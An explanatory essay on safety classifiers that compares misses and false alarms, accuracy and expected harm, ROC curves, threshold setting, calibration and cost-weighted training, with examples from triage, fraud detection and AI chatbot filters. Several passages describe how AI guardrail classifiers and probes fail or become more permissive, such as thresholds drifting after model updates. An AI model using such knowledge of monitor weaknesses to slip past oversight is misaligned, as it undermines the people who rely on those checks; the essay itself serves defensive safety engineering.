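# When a more accurate safety classifier makes the overall system less safe

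## What a safety classifier does and the two ways it can be wrong

A safety classifier is a model or rule that labels each case as dangerous or safe. A "dangerous" label triggers a block, an alarm or a referral. Hospitals use such rules to decide which injured patients need a full trauma team, and email providers use them to filter spam. AI companies now use them to screen chatbot conversations.

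Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such filter. Small AI systems check traffic to the company's chatbot model, Claude Fable 5, for hazardous biology. When one of them flags a request, Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, answers instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected to block many harmless questions, and accepted this because its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious actor, such as someone developing a biological weapon, help available nowhere else. In August 2026 it announced a retrained classifier that lets more of the harmless questions through.

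Requiring stronger evidence before the filter blocks a request is a quicker way to reduce needless blocks than retraining it, which takes weeks. The table shows how this might affect a hypothetical filter that receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous.

| Outcome | Before: weak evidence is enough to block | After: the filter needs strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request, blocked | 95 | 83 |
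| Dangerous request, let through (miss) | 5 | 17 |
| Safe request, blocked (false alarm) | 495 | 99 |
| Safe request, let through | 9,405 | 9,801 |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 95.0% | 98.8% |

The filter used to make 500 errors and now makes 116, so its accuracy, the most familiar measure of performance, has improved a good deal. But 17 dangerous requests now reach the chatbot, up from 5.

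### Misses, false alarms and accuracy

Every yes-or-no safety decision has one of the four outcomes in the table, two of which are errors. A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous case that the classifier labels safe. A false alarm, or false positive, is a safe case that it labels dangerous. "Positive" here means dangerous.

Raw counts depend on the amount of traffic, so people who evaluate classifiers usually work with rates. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that the classifier misses, and the change raises it from 5% (5 of 100) to 17% (17 of 100). Sensitivity, or recall, is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that the classifier flags, and the change lowers it from 5% (495 of 9,900) to 1% (99 of 9,900). The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, here 1%.

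Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. It follows from the other three quantities:

accuracy = 1 − (base rate × miss rate) − ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

With a base rate of 1%, this sum gives the miss rate a weight of 0.01 and the false-alarm rate a weight of 0.99. A filter that blocked nothing would score 99% on the same traffic, higher than either version in the table. Accuracy counts each error once, whatever its consequences, so when danger is rare it mostly measures how the classifier treats safe cases. Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli (2022) argue more generally, in *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms*, that the usual measures of classifier performance were developed without safety in mind and may give no meaningful evidence on whether a classifier belongs in a system whose failure can injure people.

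Readers who compare studies also need to check the denominator of each percentage. In trauma medicine, for example, *Effectiveness of a two-tiered trauma team activation system* (Abu-Aiada, Quint and colleagues, 2024) defines the over-triage rate as the share of flagged patients who turn out to have minor injuries. The false-alarm rate is instead the share of patients with minor injuries who are flagged. The two rates can differ widely. Before the change, the invented filter has a false-alarm rate of only 5%, but 84% of the requests it blocks (495 of 590) are safe.

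### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers label a case in two steps, which Gharib and colleagues describe separately. The model first gives the case a numerical score. A decision rule then turns the score into a label, usually by flagging cases that score above a threshold and passing those below it.

Errors arise because the scores of dangerous and safe cases overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes have readings from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 can come from either kind of eye, so no cut-off sorts them all correctly. Lowering the cut-off finds more of the diseased eyes but also flags more of the healthy ones, and raising it does the reverse.

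Their mammography example illustrates the trade-off with numbers. Suppose a radiologist orders further tests whenever the probability of breast cancer reaches 5%. This might find 80 of every 100 cancers but also alarm 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If the radiologist reads the images the same way but lowers the threshold to 2%, this might find 95 of every 100 cancers and alarm 50 of every 100 healthy women. The miss rate and false-alarm rate that a threshold produces are together called an operating point. Here, the 5% threshold gives a 20% miss rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, while the 2% threshold gives a 5% miss rate and a 50% false-alarm rate.

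The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows a classifier's operating points at every possible threshold, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom of the graph and sensitivity up the side. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing, and ends in the top right, where it flags everything. Random guessing would produce a diagonal line between these corners. A useful classifier's curve bows towards the top left corner, where it would catch every dangerous case with no false alarms. The base rate does not affect the curve, because sensitivity is calculated only from dangerous cases and the false-alarm rate only from safe ones.

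Because the curve bends, equal reductions in one kind of error can cause different increases in the other. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) gives an example with made-up figures from account recovery, where a classifier decides whether a person locked out of an account is its real owner. Turning away 0.2% of real owners instead of 0.3% might raise the share of hackers admitted from 0.3% to 0.42%. Turning away only 0.1% might raise it to 2%.

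A threshold such as "5% probability of cancer" also assumes that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the cases a calibrated classifier scores at 5%, about 5 in 100 are dangerous. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank cases. If a software fault halved all of a calibrated classifier's scores, the cases would keep their order and the ROC curve would not change. But the 5% threshold would now pass cases with a real risk of up to 10%, and the operator would get more misses than intended.

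### Conservatism is different from poor quality

A conservative safety classifier is deliberately set to raise more false alarms so that it misses fewer dangerous cases. This setting is a choice of operating point on a given curve of false alarms against misses. The classifier's quality is its ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones, and it determines which curve is available.

A high rate of false alarms can come from a cautious setting or from an inaccurate classifier. For example, a crude word list that blocks 10% of safe requests and misses 20% of dangerous ones does worse on both counts than the original filter in the table. It would be wrong to call the word list cautious, because a better classifier could reduce both errors at once. The original filter's operator can reduce false alarms only by accepting more misses, unless someone improves the model.

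Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology and engineering from which the ROC curve comes, gives each property its own number. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use the standard formulas, in which H is the share of dangerous cases flagged and F is the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the typical score of a dangerous case and that of a safe one. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means the classifier flags more cases. For the invented filter, d′ is about 3.3 both before and after the change, while c rises from 0 to about 0.7, so the filter distinguishes dangerous cases from safe ones as well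 as before but flags fewer cases. The formulas assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not do, so d′ and c are a convenient summary but should not replace the rates themselves.

Two classifiers can have nearly the same overall score and differ almost entirely in their criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pair, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, in a test of whether language models know when to use an external tool. Their balanced accuracies (the average of a model's accuracy on examples that need the tool and its accuracy on examples that don't) were 0.65 and 0.64. The gemma model rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while the Phi model used it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The paper calls the gemma model "conservative" because it is reluctant to act, whereas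 a conservative safety classifier is one that readily raises an alarm.

Instructions to be careful seem to change mainly the criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 language models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. The prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused, and had smaller and less consistent effects on how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. The three most advanced models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the finding is based mainly on the ten smaller, openly available ones.

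An outside observer often cannot tell whether a classifier's quality or its threshold has changed. Anthropic attributes its August update to a classifier that had become better at separating harmless questions from ambiguous ones, which would be a gain in quality, and says the new version still generally fires on harmful content. But the announcement quantifies only the drop in blocked requests, which could equally come from a higher threshold. Miss rates from before and after the update would show which had changed.

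### What each error costs, and who pays

In most safety-critical systems, the two errors have very different consequences. Gharib and colleagues describe a classifier that watches a car's internal network for intruders. A missed attack may give the attacker control of the brakes or steering, while a false alarm may make the car needlessly cut its connection to the outside world. They treat misses as the direct cause of accidents, and false alarms mostly as a loss of availability and usability.

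The two errors also affect different people. In trauma care, a miss harms the patient, who gets too small a team too late, while a false alarm mainly burdens the hospital, as Abu-Aiada and colleagues note. If a chatbot's classifier misses a request for help with a weapon, the victims would probably be people who had never used the chatbot, whereas a false alarm affects a user with an innocent question.

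False alarms can also harm people, though less directly. Trauma teams and ambulances are limited, and *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, a study of simulated mass-casualty incidents, warns that too many urgent labels can overwhelm emergency services and delay treatment for the patients who need it immediately. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the block. Some of that research would presumably have helped patients.

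How much harm a false alarm does depends heavily on the fallback, which is what the system does with a flagged case. An answer from a less capable model does less harm than a refusal, and review by a human may do even less. A conservative threshold is easier to justify when the fallback does little harm.

The cost ratio is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. In the table, the higher threshold removes 396 false alarms and adds 12 misses, or 33 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. The change was worth making only if letting one dangerous request through is less bad than 33 needless blocks, which is a judgement about harm that can't be calculated from the data. For weapons, letting the request through seems clearly worse. The ratio can also be below one, meaning that a false alarm is worse than a miss. Bursztein reports that Gmail's developers deliberately let through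 more spam (0.1% of it) to lose fewer genuine emails (0.05%), because users mind a lost message more than a second spent deleting junk. Professional standards sometimes imply a ratio without stating it. Under the American College of Surgeons guideline cited by Abu-Aiada and colleagues, a trauma centre should under-triage fewer than 5% of its severely injured patients, but up to 35% of its full-team call-outs may prove unnecessary. The right threshold for a system depends on both this ratio and the base rate.

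### Shields, triage and moderation

Most of the evidence on how these choices work in practice comes from three fields. One is reinforcement learning, where a software agent learns by trial and error. A shield stops the agent from taking unsafe actions, either by offering it only safe ones or by replacing an unsafe choice. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that some shields estimate the probability that an action will lead to harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold, which designers can set to be more or less restrictive.

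Medical triage sorts patients by urgency, and software such as symptom checkers and chatbots increasingly does this work. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews these tools. In triage, a miss is called under-triage and means rating an urgent condition as less urgent than it is. A false alarm is called over-triage and means sending a patient to a higher level of care than the condition requires.

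Language model moderation includes filters, like the one around Fable 5, and the model's own decisions to refuse. A miss means a user gets help with something harmful, and a false alarm means someone with a legitimate request doesn't get help.

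## How accuracy can rise while expected harm rises

It is tempting to assume that a more accurate safety classifier makes the system around it safer. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The new classifier makes fewer errors than the old one on a set of test cases.
2. The test cases resemble the cases it will meet in use.
3. Fewer errors mean less harm.
4. Nothing else about the system changes.
5. Therefore the system becomes safer.

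Test cases are often unrepresentative, and the rest of the system may well change. For instance, staff may check less carefully once they hear that the software has improved. But even without these problems, fewer errors do not always mean less harm. The invented request filter, for example, made fewer errors at its higher threshold but let more dangerous requests through.

Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, find it hard to imagine a field where both kinds of error are equally bad. One of their examples is mushroom picking, where mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is far worse than the reverse.

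### Weighing misses against false alarms

Expected harm is the average cost per case when each error counts at its own cost:

expected harm = (base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

If both costs equal one, the formula gives the share of wrong decisions, which is one minus accuracy. Choosing the most accurate classifier is therefore the same as minimising expected harm with a cost ratio of one.

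Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The old version misses 2% of the dangerous cases and flags 10% of the safe ones. The new version misses 20% and flags 2%. The table shows the total harm across all cases, measured in units of one false alarm.

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20 | 200 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 1,980 |
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 97.8% |
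| Total harm if a miss is as bad as 1 false alarm | 9,920 | 2,180 |
| Total harm if a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms | 10,100 | 3,980 |
| Total harm if a miss is as bad as 44 false alarms | 10,780 | 10,780 |
| Total harm if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms | 11,900 | 21,980 |

The new classifier makes 180 more misses and 7,920 fewer false alarms than the old one, or 44 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. It is worse overall if a miss does more than 44 times as much harm as a false alarm.

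More generally, when an upgrade adds misses but reduces false alarms, accuracy rises if the upgrade avoids more than one false alarm per extra miss. Expected harm rises if it avoids fewer false alarms per extra miss than the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. Both happen when the number avoided per extra miss is between one and that ratio, which is a wide range when the ratio is in the hundreds.

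The break-even point also depends on the base rate. The same two classifiers would break even when a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm if 10% of cases were dangerous, and 444 times as bad if 0.1% were. An operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms should therefore accept the upgrade where danger is very rare and refuse it where danger is more common.

The formula simplifies by treating every miss as equally harmful. If most of the 180 extra misses were mild cases, the upgrade could be worthwhile even though the average dangerous case is very serious. Provost and Fawcett acknowledge this limit and suggest counting more serious cases several times when evaluating a classifier.

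Some operators don't need a cost ratio because they have a fixed limit on misses. A trauma centre held to the 5% limit on under-triage could not use a classifier with a 20% miss rate, however many needless call-outs it prevented.

### Resetting the threshold

A defender of the new classifier could reply that the problem in the example is a badly chosen threshold, not the classifier. If the new version is better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones, the operator can lower its threshold until the miss rate is back at 2%, and should then get fewer false alarms than with the old version.

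This reply is correct if the new classifier's ROC curve never falls below the old one's. The new classifier can then match the old one's sensitivity at any operating point with no more false alarms. When it does, expected harm stays the same or falls, whatever the base rate and however harmful each type of error is. Provost and Fawcett say that only a classifier with this kind of advantage along the whole curve can be declared better without knowing those harms.

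The advantage also holds for decisions with more than two options, such as passing a request, blocking it or sending it to a human reviewer. This follows from Blackwell's 1951 theorem, which states that one source of information is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when adding noise to the first could reproduce the second (*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, 2026). *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) shows that when there are only two possibilities to tell apart, such as "dangerous" and "safe", an ROC curve that is nowhere below another guarantees this.

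But someone has to reset the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured what happens when no one does. They studied probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one other comparison, the rate fell to half its intended level or less, so the filter had unintentionally become more permissive.

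The probes still ranked prompts almost as well as before. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random dangerous prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the study's first phase.

Restoring a miss rate is harder because it requires labelled examples of dangerous cases, which are often scarce. With 50 examples, a 2% miss rate means one missed case, which is too few to set a threshold with any confidence. Some classifiers also output only a label and no score, so there is no threshold to reset.

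### When ROC curves cross

The defender's reply fails if the new classifier's curve drops below the old one's at high sensitivity. Suppose the two classifiers in the example have the following operating points.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate, old classifier | False-alarm rate, new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 6% | 5% |
| 5% | 8% | 12% |
| 2% | 10% | 30% |

The new classifier is better at miss rates of 10% and 20%, and the old one is better at 5% and 2%. If the operator resets the new classifier to a 2% miss rate, both classifiers make 20 misses, but the new one raises 29,700 false alarms and the old one raises 9,900.

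The operator could instead pick the least harmful threshold in the table for each classifier. The new classifier then does less total harm if a miss is less than about 59 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the old one does less above that ratio. Choosing thresholds this way raises the break-even ratio from 44 to 59. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the old classifier's lowest total harm is 11,900 and the new one's is 14,950.

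Curves can cross because classifiers are good at different things. Provost and Fawcett describe two classifiers that each rank 100 cases, half of them dangerous. Classifier A detects a feature found in 20 of the dangerous cases and none of the safe ones. It ranks those 20 at the top and orders the rest at random. Classifier B detects a feature found in 20 of the safe cases and none of the dangerous ones. It ranks those 20 at the bottom and orders the rest at random.

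Each classifier can reach an accuracy of about 70% at best. Classifier A does so by flagging only its top 20 cases, which produces 30 misses and no false alarms. Classifier B does so by flagging all but its bottom 20, which produces 30 false alarms and no misses. To be sure of missing nothing, an operator using classifier A would have to flag all 100 cases. Recognising clearly safe cases is what matters at very low miss rates, and a classifier can remain poor at this while becoming much better at spotting blatant danger.

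Ratigan and Cowen (2024), in *The VOROS*, built two simple fraud detectors, each using a single feature of the data, from records of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. The detectors' ROC curves cross. One has an area under the curve of 85.3% and the other 79.5%, but the one with the smaller area does less harm if a missed fraud costs more than about 2,100 times as much as a false alarm. This threshold is calculated from the point where the paper found the two detectors equal, using the fraud rate in the data.

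Ratigan and Cowen recommend the detector with the smaller area when the fraud rate is between 0.1% and 1% and a miss is 500 to 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm. This range seems too broad, because their calculation pairs the 0.1% rate only with the 5,000 ratio and the 1% rate only with the 500 ratio. It omits combinations such as a 0.1% rate and a ratio of 500, where their own dividing line favours the other detector.

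One classifier is rarely best at every operating point. Provost and Fawcett cite a 1997 study in which Andrew Bradley compared six learning methods on six medical datasets. No method had the best curve throughout on any of the datasets. In a study by Provost, Fawcett and Ron Kohavi, a single method was best throughout on only one of ten datasets. Some of the differences were small, and the curves did not necessarily cross at high sensitivity, so we can't infer from these results how often resetting a threshold would fail. But they are a reason for operators to compare the curves before relying on a new threshold.

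Curves can also cross at the other end, where false alarms are few. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as safety classifiers, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning made the models more accurate overall. But with its threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, a fine-tuned Llama model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

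The researchers trace this to overconfidence. Reasoning pushed the model's scores towards the extremes even when its verdict was wrong, so a stricter threshold could no longer separate mistaken flags from correct ones. Reasoning did better only where more false alarms were acceptable. The more accurate version may therefore make the system safer for an operator who can tolerate those false alarms, but it would make the system much less safe for one who must keep them to 1%.

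When two classifiers' curves cross, an operator can combine them instead of choosing one permanently. Provost and Fawcett prove that a hybrid can do at least as well as the best available classifier under any costs and base rate. The hybrid keeps every classifier that is best under some conditions and uses whichever suits the current ones. In the example above, it would use the new classifier at a cost ratio of 10 and the old one at 100. Chegini and colleagues got the benefits of both modes by combining the scores from each. If an operator can run both versions, a new classifier with a crossing curve is worth adding even where it shouldn't replace the old one.

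### Giving up accuracy on purpose

In two control-engineering studies, researchers did the opposite, accepting lower accuracy to reduce misses, which they penalised more heavily during training. The results show how much accuracy can fall when misses are reduced this way. Whether training is the best stage to account for some errors being more harmful than others is a separate question.

Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, wanted to predict when a self-adjusting controller would keep a simulated system within set limits. The system's behaviour depended on two uncertain parameters, and a combination of the two counted as safe if the system stayed within one unit of its planned path throughout a 40-second run. The researchers trained a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes, on a small number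 of simulated runs, then compared its labels with the true outcomes across a grid of about 36,400 combinations.

With equal penalties for both errors, the classifier got 2.58% of cases wrong, and 1.30% were misses, meaning unsafe combinations that it labelled safe. Making the penalty for a miss five times the penalty for a false alarm eliminated the misses but raised total error to 9.50%. On a separate validation set, the same change cut misses from 2.80% to zero and raised total error from 4.44% to 9.60%.

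If the grid percentages are all shares of the same total, the heavier penalty added about six false alarms for each miss it removed. That trade is worthwhile if a miss means a crash and a false alarm means ruling out a usable operating condition. An existing mathematical proof of safety for the same controller covers no unsafe combinations, but it also excludes 35% of the safe ones. The proof guarantees that no unsafe combination is accepted, while the classifier has only been shown to have zero misses in testing.

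Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the penalty in smaller steps in *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions*. They simulated a two-part robot arm working around stacked cargo, and trained a small neural network on 5,792 labelled positions to recognise those where the tip of the arm would enter the unsafe region. The table shows the network's errors on those same positions as the penalty for a miss rose and the penalty for a false alarm stayed at 1.

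| Cost of a miss in training | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 82 | 97.25% |
| 2 | 19 | 157 | 96.96% |
| 5 | 1 | 314 | 94.56% |
| 6.92 | 0 | 387 | 93.32% |
| 10 | 0 | 482 | 91.68% |

Doubling the penalty for a miss from 1 to 2 eliminated 58 misses and added 75 false alarms, with little change in accuracy. Eliminating the last miss required raising the penalty from 5 to 6.92, which added another 73 false alarms. Penalties above 6.92 only added more false alarms, because the network already detected every unsafe position. Hu and colleagues therefore chose 6.92 to control the arm. In the simulation, the arm reached its target without a collision, although the unsafe region expanded three times on the way and the network had to be updated each time.

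Full recall on the training positions does not show that the network will catch every unsafe position. It was trained on the right answers for those positions, and it could still miss an unsafe position that lies between them. Hu and colleagues prove that it will not miss such a position if the unsafe training positions are close enough together, but users would have to check that condition for each new environment.

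A safety wrapper gives up accuracy in another way, by checking each output of an unchanged classifier and withholding those that are likely to be wrong. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) presents a wrapper called SPROUT, which combines several signs of uncertainty, such as low confidence in the output or disagreement with other classifiers. A second model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect outputs, uses these signs to decide whether to release or withhold the output.

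Counted over all cases, wrapping has two effects:

accuracy after wrapping = original accuracy − share of cases with a correct output withheld

error rate after wrapping = original error rate − share of cases with a wrong output withheld

The wrapper can never raise accuracy in this sense, because it does not correct any answers, but it can raise accuracy among the released outputs alone. Anyone comparing a wrapped classifier with an unwrapped one therefore needs to know which accuracy they are looking at.

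Zoppi and colleagues tested SPROUT with eight classifiers on four datasets they had not used to train it. In the best case, a classifier for network attacks was wrong 22.63% of the time. SPROUT withheld 22.64% of the classifier's outputs, including every error and almost no correct answers. In a less successful case, SPROUT halved the error rate but lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 80.2%, because about 40% of the outputs it withheld had been correct.

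An abstention can also do harm, which adds a third term to expected harm. In the less successful case, SPROUT withheld about 1.7 outputs for each error it removed, so it reduces expected harm if an average error is more than 1.7 times as bad as an abstention. But SPROUT looks for both kinds of error, and an operator who mainly fears misses would want to know how many of the removed errors are misses.

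The surrounding system also has to respond safely when the classifier withholds an answer. If it lets those cases through by default, a dangerous case does as much damage as it would if the classifier had wrongly called it safe. Zoppi and colleagues expect systems to manage missing outputs easily, which is plausible when a machine can stop or a person can take over. It is less plausible for a car in fast traffic, or for a team of reviewers who suddenly have to handle more than a fifth of all cases.

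## Putting unequal costs into the training loss, the threshold or a constraint

Quindlen and colleagues and Hu and colleagues weighted misses more heavily when training their classifiers. A designer can instead lower the threshold after ordinary training, or set a maximum miss rate without weighing misses against false alarms. If a classifier could learn the exact probability of danger in every case, all three methods could produce the same decisions. Real classifiers learn imperfectly, so the choice of method can change how much harm gets through.

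### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Suppose a case has probability p of being dangerous. Flagging it causes a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and passing it causes a miss with probability p:

expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

expected cost of passing = p × cost of a miss

Flagging has the lower expected cost when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

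If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. Flagging 100 cases that each have a 1% risk would cause about 99 false alarms and prevent about one miss, so the harm caused would equal the harm prevented. If a miss is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%, which maximises accuracy.

The cost of a miss here means the extra harm from passing a dangerous case instead of catching it. It excludes, for example, any lasting damage that a severely injured patient would suffer even with the full trauma team.

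*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Pauker and Kassirer with an early version of this reasoning for clinical decisions, and calls Charles Elkan's 2001 overview the canonical one in machine learning.

The base rate does not appear in the rule because p already reflects it. When danger becomes rarer, a calibrated classifier gives lower probabilities and fewer cases exceed 1%. An operator who sets a threshold on a raw score, such as eye pressure, has to account for the base rate separately.

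A threshold as low as 1% works only if the classifier's small probabilities are right. If the classifier gives 0.5% to a group of cases whose real risk is 3%, the system will pass them all, although flagging them would prevent one miss for every 32 false alarms. Accuracy would not reveal the problem, because both figures are far below 50%. Checking small probabilities also takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 cases with a stated risk of 1%, about 10 should be dangerous, but chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 16.

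*Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) cites research showing that some deep image classifiers are overconfident and that many newer ones are well calibrated. If a classifier is poorly calibrated, the operator can fit a curve that converts its scores to the frequencies observed in a separate set of labelled cases. Alternatively, the operator can try every threshold on those cases and keep the least harmful one. Both methods need enough dangerous examples to be reliable.

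### Weighting the loss

Most classifiers learn by reducing a loss, which is a number that measures how far their outputs are from the right answers. The usual choice is cross-entropy. If the classifier gives a case probability p of being dangerous, then

loss if the case is dangerous = −log p

loss if the case is safe = −log(1 − p)

For cases whose true probability of danger is q, the average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). This is lowest when p equals q, so training pushes the outputs towards the true probabilities. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper.

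Class-weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss on dangerous cases by a weight w₁ and the loss on safe cases by a weight w₀. The average loss is then lowest when

p = w₁q ÷ (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

With weights of 99 to 1, a true probability of 2% gives 1.98 ÷ (1.98 + 0.98), or about 67%. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities.

| True probability of danger | Output that minimises the weighted loss |
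|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

With these weights, a true probability of 1% becomes an output of 50%. Training with the weights and flagging outputs above 50% therefore gives the same decisions as training without them and flagging outputs above 1%, provided that both classifiers learn perfectly.

The weighted outputs are no longer probabilities, and people who read them as probabilities will overestimate the danger. Caplin and colleagues trained CheXNeXt, a neural network that looks for disease in chest X-rays, to detect pneumonia with several different weights. Its outputs closely followed the formula. They warn that the scores produced by a weight of about 99 to 1, which the network's original developers used, are extremely misleading about the likelihood of pneumonia. Anyone who knows the weights can convert the scores back:

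q = (p ÷ w₁) ÷ (p ÷ w₁ + (1 − p) ÷ w₀)

A designer who forgets this step may count the 99-to-1 weighting twice. If the outputs already include it, a 1% threshold would flag every case with a true risk above about 0.01%, which is right only if a miss is 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Why weighting can make a classifier learn less

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether weighting during training works as well as adjusting the outputs later. They trained a neural network to sort chest X-rays by diagnosis, using 91,324 images that each had a single label, either a disease or "no finding". They also adapted an existing image model to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes.

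In most of the experiments, the researchers picked one class and gave it 99 times the weight of any other. In a further X-ray experiment, they weighted every class by how rare it was. They trained one version of each model on the weighted loss and another on ordinary cross-entropy, then converted the second version's outputs using the many-class form of the formula above.

They trained each version five times and compared the two on new images. One measure was the weighted loss, which only the weighted version had been trained to reduce. The other was classification utility, which gives credit for each correct answer according to the weight of its true class. The table shows the averages.

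| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, later adjustment | Reduction in loss | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 2.25% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0.00% |
| All X-ray classes, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.73% | 4.00% |
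| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.10% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.94% |

Later adjustment gave a lower average loss than weighted training in all seven comparisons. In every comparison except infiltration, the worst run with later adjustment had a lower loss than the best run with weighted training. The gains in utility were mostly smaller, because better probabilities improve utility only when they change the final label. For cardiomegaly and infiltration, the two methods had the same average utility to three decimal places.

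For each run, Autor and colleagues report the best result from any stage of training, and they chose that stage using the test images. This inflates both methods' results, but it does not explain the pneumonia result, because later adjustment did better at every stage of every run. A more important limitation for safety is that utility combines both kinds of error, so the figures do not show how many cases of pneumonia each version would miss.

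Without an adjusted threshold, the model trained on ordinary cross-entropy did significantly worse on the weighted loss than the model trained with weights. A team that cannot be sure anyone will set the right threshold later may therefore be better off training with weights.

Autor and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing learning, which finds the features that separate one kind of case from another, from choosing, which turns what the model has learned into an output. Loss weights change the choosing step in the right way but can discourage learning. With weights of 99 to 1, a case with a true risk of 10% gets an output of 92%, and one with a true risk of 50% gets 99%. Learning to tell these cases apart would barely reduce the loss, so training does little to find the features that distinguish them.

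Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a formula that shows where this effect is strongest. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, weighting multiplies the benefit of separating cases with risks close to q by

w₀w₁ ÷ ((1 − q)w₀ + qw₁)

With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, this factor is about 0.9 at a risk of 0.1%, 0.5 at 1% and 0.02 at 50%. Weighting therefore removes most of the incentive to distinguish moderate-risk cases from high-risk ones. For a safety classifier with a threshold of 1%, that may not matter much, since the system would flag all of those cases anyway. Weighting could still be harmful if the features that separate moderate-risk from high-risk cases would also have helped the model to recognise low-risk ones.

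Gans uses this kind of comparison to prove that training without weights and applying the costs later is at least as good for every possible set of costs. The proof relies on three main assumptions:

1. Training stops short of perfect knowledge because finer distinctions take more data, computing or model capacity.
2. Weighting reduces the benefit of making finer distinctions.
3. One of the two trained models is at least as informative as the other for every decision, so the two do not simply have different strengths.

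In an invented example, unweighted training divides 10,000 cases into two equal groups with risks of 1.4% and 0.2%. Weighted training separates the cases less well, into equal groups with risks of 0.9% and 0.7%. A miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is a risk of 1%. The unweighted model flags the riskier group, which leaves 10 misses and causes 4,930 false alarms, for a total harm of 5,920 in units of one false alarm. After the weighted model's outputs are converted back to probabilities, neither group reaches 1%. Because this model separates the cases less well, no threshold does better than flagging nothing, which leaves 80 misses and a total harm of 7,920.

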